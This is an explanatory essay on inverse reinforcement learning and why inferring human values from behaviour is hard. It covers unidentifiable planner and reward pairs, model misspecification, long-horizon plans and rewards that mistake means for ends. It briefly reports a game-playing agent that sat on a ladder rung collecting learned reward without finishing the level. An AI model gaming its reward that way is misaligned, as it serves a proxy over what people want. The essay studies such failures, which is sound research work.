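A program that learned from a random sample of people would also observe addiction, cruelty and neglect. If it assumed near-optimal choice, it would treat the results as things people want. Learning only from admirable people would avoid some of this, but deciding who is admirable already requires a view about values. Removing bad examples raises the same difficulty, because people who would agree that a helicopter has crashed may not agree that someone has wasted her life.

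Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, collect evidence that people's standards of rationality vary. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values. A committee that removed the irrational examples from a record of human behaviour might therefore produce a different record if it had different members or met on a different day.

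This is less of a problem for narrow value learning. A user who wants an appointment on Tuesday can say whether the assistant booked the right one, so she can be both the demonstrator and the judge.

### Unlimited data on human behaviour

More data would not remove the need for a standard. In 2015, Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem", in which a program has to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants. The program has unlimited computing power and a table of everything she would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano thinks this problem remains wide open.

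The table already predicts the person perfectly, so better predictions cannot help. A machine that followed the table would do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better than her, the machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, does not work for a model of human error, because two models can predict the same action while only one classifies it as a mistake. The error models in use are also very simple. Most add random noise to otherwise sensible choices, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing all their behaviour. He adds that a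 principled search for what the brain optimises might well yield "reproductive success" rather than the human values researchers are looking for.

Christiano considers inferring users' preferences a particularly promising way to work on AI safety, partly because researchers can start with today's systems. He thinks IRL in simple domains might become a building block for something more general.

### Five explanations of one driver

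Mindermann and Armstrong proved theorems about a similar worry. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns her reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

Suppose a driver takes the bridge to work every morning. The bridge usually takes 10 minutes, and the tunnel takes 15. On some mornings there is a queue and the bridge takes 25 minutes, but she takes it anyway. Her friends say she wants to get to work quickly and forgets to check the traffic. Other explanations fit her behaviour equally well. The last two columns show which route a car designed to give her what she wants would take under each explanation.

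| How she chooses | What she wants | Car's route, no queue | Car's route, queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, but forgets to check the traffic | Short trips | Bridge | Tunnel |
| In the same way, but aiming for the opposite of what she wants | Long trips | Tunnel | Bridge |
| Perfectly | To take the bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| As badly as possible | To avoid the bridge | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| By a fixed rule | Nothing | Either | Either |

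All five explanations predict that she will take the bridge every morning, but they differ on what the car should do. Watching her under new conditions would not show which explanation is right. The observer could use roadworks to infer how much a driver values a view only by assuming that she reliably picks the route she likes better. Without some such assumption, an observer can adjust the planner to fit whatever she does.

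For any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine can do without knowing the reward function. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

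### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can produce the policy with a little extra code, by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
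2. Some strange pairs need only the policy and a little extra code. These are a perfect planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does, the worst possible planner with the opposite reward, and a fixed rule with no reward. They are therefore among the shortest pairs.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. The reversed pair is about as short as the original.
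4. A reasonable pair, which agrees with human judgements about when people act irrationally, is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to include information about mistakes that the policy does not contain.
5. A preference for simplicity will therefore favour strange pairs, and it cannot distinguish a reasonable reward from its opposite.

For example, suppose the shortest program for the driver's policy is 10,000 characters long and applying a planner to a reward takes 20. Her friends' explanation must then be at least 9,980 characters long, because otherwise adding those 20 would give a shorter program for the policy. The fixed rule with no reward might take 10,030. Her friends' explanation could therefore be at most 50 characters shorter, and a difference that small depends on the programming language.

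Mindermann and Armstrong prove the first three steps for any language that can express these operations briefly. They argue for step 4 but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every such effect.

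Step 4 is also the easiest to doubt. If the shortest program for someone's policy already applies a planner to a reward, the strange pairs contain that planner and reward plus some extra code, so a reasonable pair might be the shortest. But human brains may not maximise anything like a reward function, and even if the shortest program did contain a planner and a reward, they might not be ones the driver's friends would recognise. Step 3 would also still hold, so simplicity alone would give little reason to prefer her reward to its opposite.

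The problem that step 3 raises for simplicity matters more for a machine that is meant to help someone than for a physicist who wants predictions. A physicist can always add two changes to a theory that cancel each other out, but both versions predict the same things, so it makes little difference which is right. The machine has to act on the reward by itself, without the planner, and a reversed reward would lead it to do the opposite of what the person wants. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar distinction between attributing beliefs and desires to people to predict them and working out their preferences to satisfy them.

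### Modest assumptions about people

Mindermann and Armstrong write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a program to learn the rest from data.

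Two assumptions are enough to choose among the five explanations of the driver's behavior. The first, that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, rules out that she wants long trips or wants to avoid the bridge. The second, that people usually want ordinary things such as more time, rules out that she wants the bridge for its own sake or wants nothing at all. That leaves her friends' explanation.

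More ordinary explanations are harder to rule out. Perhaps the driver knows about the queue and stays on the bridge for the view, which would have to be worth more than 10 minutes to her. Many people enjoy views and many forget to check the traffic, so we can't tell which explanation is true of her from what people are generally like. A helpful car should take the tunnel if she forgot to check, but stay on the bridge if she likes the view.

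The car could ask her. A reader of Christiano's essay similarly suggested that a machine unsure of someone's preferences could default to protecting that person's ability to act for herself. Here, the car might tell her about the queue and let her choose. This is sensible for a commute, but it works less well for choices that people find hard to understand even when they have the facts.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a more realistic model of planning, in which people plan a little, act, and then plan again. A program using this model can infer goals from poor sequences of actions as well as optimal ones, because the model allows for people with sensible goals who fail by not planning far enough ahead. The researchers built in this model of planning rather than learning it from the behaviour, and it covers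 only mistakes that come from limited planning.

### Errors that leave the reward usable

Any practical set of assumptions will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors matter for three common models of behaviour. In the optimality model, the person always takes a best action. In the Boltzmann model, better actions are exponentially more likely, much as better routes are in the taxi model. In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her choices.

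The analysis assumes that the program knows the person's policy perfectly, and uses two standards for the inferred reward. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
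| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong size of bonus |

The result for the Boltzmann model is encouraging. Suppose a driver can choose between route A with a cost of 10, route B with a cost of 11 and route C with a cost of 13. She takes A 80% of the time and otherwise picks B or C at random, so each gets 10%. A program that assumes the Boltzmann model infers from these 8-to-1 ratios that B and C each cost about 2.1 more than A, since the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1. These estimates are wrong, but the program still identifies A as the best route.

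The program also rates B and C equally, although B is better by 2. If route A closed, the program would have no basis for choosing B over C.

The assumption that people choose the best action more often than any other also rules out many human errors. The forgetful driver takes the slower route every time there is a queue, and a procrastinator may usually do what she herself would consider worse.

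### How a small error can become a large one

None of the three models can tolerate an error in the discount factor or in the description of what each action leads to. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought that slight errors of this kind would probably still produce a reward similar to the true one, but they left the question for later. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is not guaranteed.

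One measure of the distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is about as informative as one chosen at random.

One of their theorems concerns a program that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor. It has three conditions:

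- The true reward could be any reward function.
- The person's actions make some difference to what happens next.
- According to the assumed model, moving reward between earlier and later steps does not affect behaviour if the discounted totals still balance. All three common models have this property.

Under these conditions, no program that relies on the model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor.

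A trip with an optional stop shows why. Going straight to the destination is worth 0. For the trip with the stop, the table gives two possible rewards for the two legs and the total value under two discount factors.

| | First leg | Second leg | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward 2 | 905 | −1,000 | 5 | −5 |

If the traveller's discount factor is 0.90, stopping is worth 5 to her under both rewards. She behaves the same way with either, so no program can tell them apart. At 0.91, stopping is better under reward 1 and going straight on is better under reward 2. A program that assumes 0.91 will therefore infer the wrong reward in at least one of the two cases. A smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same mistake if the gain on the first leg and the loss on the second are larger.

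A similar theorem covers errors about how the world works. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid, where trying to go right may move it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any of these moves, while another subtracts 1 point for the straight move and gives 2 points for either diagonal. If the three outcomes are equally likely, trying to go right earns an average of 1 point under both rewards. Without slipping, it would earn 1 point under the first and lose 1 point under the second. A program that overlooked the slipping could therefore infer that moving straight right is rewarded when it is actually penalised.

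Both theorems describe the worst case. Reward 2 combines a very large gain with a slightly larger loss, and many ordinary preferences are not so closely balanced. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid some of their negative results. For example, they note in their earlier paper that a wrong discount factor does no harm if only a single step carries any reward. But it is hard to rule out the troublesome rewards without also ruling out the true one, as the list of minutes and lanes did on the school road.

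The theorems show that a nearly correct model of behaviour does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they do not show how often the inference goes badly wrong. The 2025 thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which combines and extends the two analyses, describes some experimental evidence on this. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested IRL with many models of bias from psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. Shah and colleagues tried learning the model of behaviour from data before inferring the reward, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

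Other researchers have replaced assumptions that people are known to violate, building IRL methods for people who avoid risk or who discount the future in ways that make them change their minds. In 2025, Skalse and Abate published a study of how far behaviour determines the reward of agents who do not discount exponentially. Such work should reduce particular errors, but the thesis argues that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

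### Why the robots did not reveal the problem

Flying a roll and driving to an address are narrow tasks. Christiano argues that people behave roughly rationally in such tasks, so a simple model of their mistakes has been good enough. He does not expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company.

The early programs assumed that demonstrators made near-optimal choices, as the "nasty" driver in the 2004 highway simulator shows. The program inferred that this driver was rewarded for collisions, but in principle a very bad driver who was trying to avoid every car could have left the same record. Abbeel and Ng knew that the program's interpretation was right because one of them had been the driver.

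Their measurements compared the program's behaviour with the demonstrator's, so they could not have detected the mistake. The taxi tests had the same limitation. A driver's next turn depends on both her reward and her planner, so a model with the wrong reward can predict the turn just as well if its planner compensates for the error.

The later helicopter system improved on its demonstrator by assuming that his mistakes varied from flight to flight, which was accurate enough for an expert. But many human biases skew choices in the same direction each time, so combining more demonstrations would not remove them.

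To expose the problem with assuming near-optimal choice, researchers would need demonstrators who make systematic mistakes, as well as independent evidence of what those people are trying to do. Engineers who want a helicopter to fly well have little reason to run that experiment, because they can collect demonstrations from a better pilot instead.

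## Short horizons and long-term goals

In the early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrators were skilled and the tasks were short. A helicopter flip takes seconds, a drive between two of Crusher's waypoints takes minutes, and a taxi trip ends when the passenger gets out. But human values also guide plans that take years, such as raising a child or training for a profession, and nobody records these from beginning to end.

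### What a short task provides

A recording of a helicopter flip covers the pilot's plan from start to finish. The pilot can also repeat the flip, so the Stanford program could compare several attempts and cancel out some of his mistakes. People usually train as doctors only once, so a program would usually have no other attempts by the same person to compare.

Failures in short tasks also show quickly. The Stanford researchers could see their helicopter oscillate, and Crusher's engineers could count its safety stops, so both groups were able to correct an unsatisfactory reward. Suppose instead that a program manages a woman's savings from the age of 30 and misjudges how she weighs spending now against security at 70. No immediate failure reveals the mistake, and she notices it too late to start again.

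Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) show in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* that observing part of a movement can be enough to recover the weights of its cost features. Their method adds one unknown for each variable in the system's state to represent the influence of the unseen future. With r candidate features and n state variables, the observed steps must supply r + n − 1 independent equations, and each step supplies at most one per control. Three features, four state variables and two controls therefore require at least three steps.

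The method, which was applied to a simulated robot arm, requires an optimal movement, known equations of motion, and a list of candidate features that includes the relevant ones. Someone watching a student halfway through medical school can't count on having any of these.

### Ninety-nine dull days

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans discussed how IRL can go wrong when its model of a person is inaccurate. Some of their examples concern what people know. For instance, a program that assumes people have full knowledge may conclude that someone who walked to a closed café wanted a walk. Other examples concern long-term plans.

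Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model based on the false assumption that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model based on her real goal can be right every day, but small mistakes can make it less accurate than the first model. If it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, its accuracy falls to 98%.

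The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If the goal took ten years of daily work, a model that wrongly treated the work as something she enjoyed would mispredict her behavior on about one day in 3,650. But if a shortcut appeared on day 50, a machine with the correct model would offer it to her, while one with the wrong model might find her more work.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues to a person's goals. A student working towards an exam chooses certain chapters and practice questions, so a model that knows about the exam should predict these details better. They call this reasonable but doubt that it always works. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the language models that were best at predicting the next word treated text as a sequence. This shows that a model closer to the underlying mechanism can predict less accurately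 on average, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with human plans.

One suggestion is to give more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. This would help, but someone has to suspect what she is working towards to know which days matter.

### Putting off a paper

In one simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of -1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she finishes by the deadline, she earns a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The program is given the utility of working and has to infer R from her choices. Alice waits until the last possible day.

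A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The first model assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, meaning that she does not care about the paper. When she then writes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns roughly to its starting value.

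The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d days divides the weight of a cost or reward by 1 + kd. This can make people put off things they care about. If k is 1 and a reward R of 4 arrives two days after the work, the reward is worth only 4/3 to the person on the day of the work.

| When Alice works | Cost as she sees it today | Reward as she sees it today | Total |
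|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −1 | 4/3 = 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Tomorrow | −1/2 = −0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each day, working tomorrow looks better to her than working today, so she puts it off. On the last day, the only alternative is never doing the work, so she does it. The second model never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the work.

The second model does better because Steinhardt and Evans included the right kind of bias among its possibilities. In the simulation, what an observer would infer also depends heavily on when the recording stops. An observer using the first model who left after day eight would have seen only waiting and drawn a confident but wrong conclusion. This kind of delay can't occur in a recording of a pilot in the middle of a roll.

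Observing someone for longer does not always reveal what they value. Their other example is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. Both a record of his whole life and the results of offering him the treatment would fit the theory that he values smoking. People who think he is addicted rely on what they already know about addiction.

### Many short records or one long one

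Most data about people consists of short records of many individuals. Economists call this repeated cross-section data if different people are observed each time, and panel data if the same people are followed. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with an election poll. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Polling different people each time would not show which happened.

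It is also hard to infer people's plans from a single evening's data. If 100 people in a sample of 1,000 are studying on a given evening, they may be the only ones who ever study, or all 1,000 may study one evening in ten. The 1,000 people may be at different stages of the same plan or have different plans. Information such as age can narrow the possibilities, but Steinhardt and Evans are unsure it would be enough.

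The largest driving dataset has this limitation too. If all 110 million trips in the Google Maps study lasted 13 minutes, the average for its car trips, they would add up to about 2,700 years of travel. But each trip ends at its destination, so the record of a drive to an evening class would not cover the class or the driver's long-term reasons for taking it.

Some internet companies follow individuals for years, but mostly online. They may record a student reading course notes and Wikipedia but miss the exam she passes and the internship she gets as a result. Collecting more of the same data would not correct this, because it would still leave out much of what people are working toward.

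In his introduction to the essay, Rohin Shah notes that this is a practical worry, which would disappear if the observer had the person's entire policy. That would supply the missing data, but the observer still wouldn't know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a program mistakes a step towards a goal for the goal itself. The mistake is small but produces the worst possible result, even though one might expect rewarding the steps to lead a machine in the right direction.

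The example has three states. In the ordinary state, the agent neither gains nor loses points, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it moves to the means, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there for as long as it likes or move on to the end, which gives it M points and returns it to the ordinary state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

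The learned reward mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state, which includes the rewards expected to follow:

learned reward = (1 − β)r + βV

Here β is the degree of mixing, between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. On average, an agent that always moves on spends 100 steps in the ordinary state for every one step at the means and one at the end, so it earns 99 points every 102 steps. The table shows what happens when β is 0.05, with the ordinary state's value set to zero.

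| | Ordinary state | Means | End | Average if the agent moves on | Average if it stays at the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Value | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 1.92 | 97.1 |
| Learned reward, 5% value | 0 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 1.02 | 3.9 |

The learned reward is still much higher for the end than for the means. But the agent can collect 3.9 points per step by staying at the means and only about 1 point per step by moving on, so it stays there forever and loses one point of true reward at each step. With these numbers, any mixture above about 2% has this effect.

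Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of mixing, the agent gets stuck if ε is small enough and M is large enough. The conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. For a 5% mixture, the second condition requires an M above 3,600, although 100 was enough in the table.

A small mixture does so much harm in this example because the agent cannot return often to the end, which has a high reward, but can stay at will in the means. The means leads to the end but has a much lower reward than average. If every attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeded, the same 5% mixture would do no harm here.

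Many human goals resemble the harmful case. For example, a patient recovers once, but treatment can continue indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Early in treatment, a therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A machine that treated resisting for a minute as a goal could keep asking for short periods of resistance and never build up to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

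Besides the hypothetical therapist, they cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward without finishing the level.

This is an actual case of the predicted failure, though only in a game. The theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of mixing is probably too restrictive for real settings. They leave a more general theorem to later work.

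### Fragments and what people expect next

The mixture can arise when people compare short clips of behaviour. A common method shows someone two clips and assumes that she prefers the one containing more reward. But she may also consider what is likely to happen after each clip ends. A chess player may prefer a clip in which her side captures the queen because the capture will probably lead to a win, even if winning is all she cares about.

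Marklund and colleagues prove that this mistake can be complete when clips are very short. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the person also counts what she expects to follow, the method learns the states' values instead of their rewards, even with unlimited data. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

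Some evidence suggests that people do look ahead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available, predicts people's choices between clips better than the reward within the clips does. The paper therefore compares complete trajectories, but this makes it harder to work out which moments made one trajectory better than another.

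These results concern choices between clips, not IRL from demonstrations. An IRL program that plans ahead can place the reward on a later goal and explain the earlier steps as ways to reach it, but only if the goal lies within its planning horizon. For example, if a student studies every evening for an exam in June, a program that treats each evening as a separate task can't represent the exam, so it has to explain the evenings by assigning reward to studying itself.

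A better model of a person's choices between clips can separate the reward during a clip from the value the person expects afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, have the program treat these as two unknowns. They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the program recovered the same reward from both.

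Learning took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. It also slowed significantly when the researchers made the expected future value larger. This is discouraging for long-term goals, where most of what matters may come after the clip ends. Comparing clips that end in the same state removes the problem, because the expected futures cancel out. Researchers can arrange this on a grid, but clips of a person's life rarely end in the same state.

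### Splitting long tasks into short ones

Another reply is that long tasks consist of short ones, and a program could learn the goal of each separately. People do seem to plan this way. Someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi without considering every possible movement. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program that doesn't account for this may infer that she likes sitting in taxis, when she never thought of borrowing a bicycle.

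In their model, people can choose familiar routines as well as single actions. They tested it in a small simulated taxi world with about 6.7 million possible rewards, giving the program five trips by a driver who used such routines. Without knowing the routines in advance, the program assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for standard IRL.

Cundy and Filan also used records of a game in which people click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. The program had to distinguish the player's target from another article equally far away, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. This is a modest improvement on data from real people, in a game where players are given the goal and usually finish within 20 clicks. They say long records remain a significant challenge because the number of ways to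 divide a record into routines can grow exponentially.

A later method, presented in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022), learns subtasks and a policy for combining them from demonstrations that nobody has divided or labelled. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on difficult robot-control tasks. This supports splitting long tasks into subtasks as a way to reproduce them, when the demonstrations show the whole task.

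A shorter horizon can even improve learning when data is scarce. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) shows that looking further ahead allows more possible policies, which makes it easier to fit a few demonstrations by accident. The paper's bound on the loss has one term for this overfitting and another for ignoring the future. The first includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor the program uses, so shortening the horizon by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides that factor by 100.

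But if the expert's own discount factor is 0.99, the second term allows a loss of up to 90% of the largest possible total. The best horizon lies in between, and Xu and colleagues choose it by testing predictions on demonstrations held back from training. Experiments on four tasks supported their analysis. For a person with 99 dull days, however, the same test could favour a one-day horizon and a reward for dull work, because together they would predict nearly every day correctly.

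Splitting a long task into parts also leaves open how the parts fit together. A program could learn separately what counts as a good evening's study, a good exam and a good job application, but it would also need a way to decide when to stop studying and apply. The learned helicopter manoeuvres needed a planner with a separate goal to put them in order. In narrow value learning, a person can do the ordering and correct the program after each part, so the program may need only the short goals. An ambitious value learner would have to do the ordering itself, using a long-term goal that none of the parts contains.
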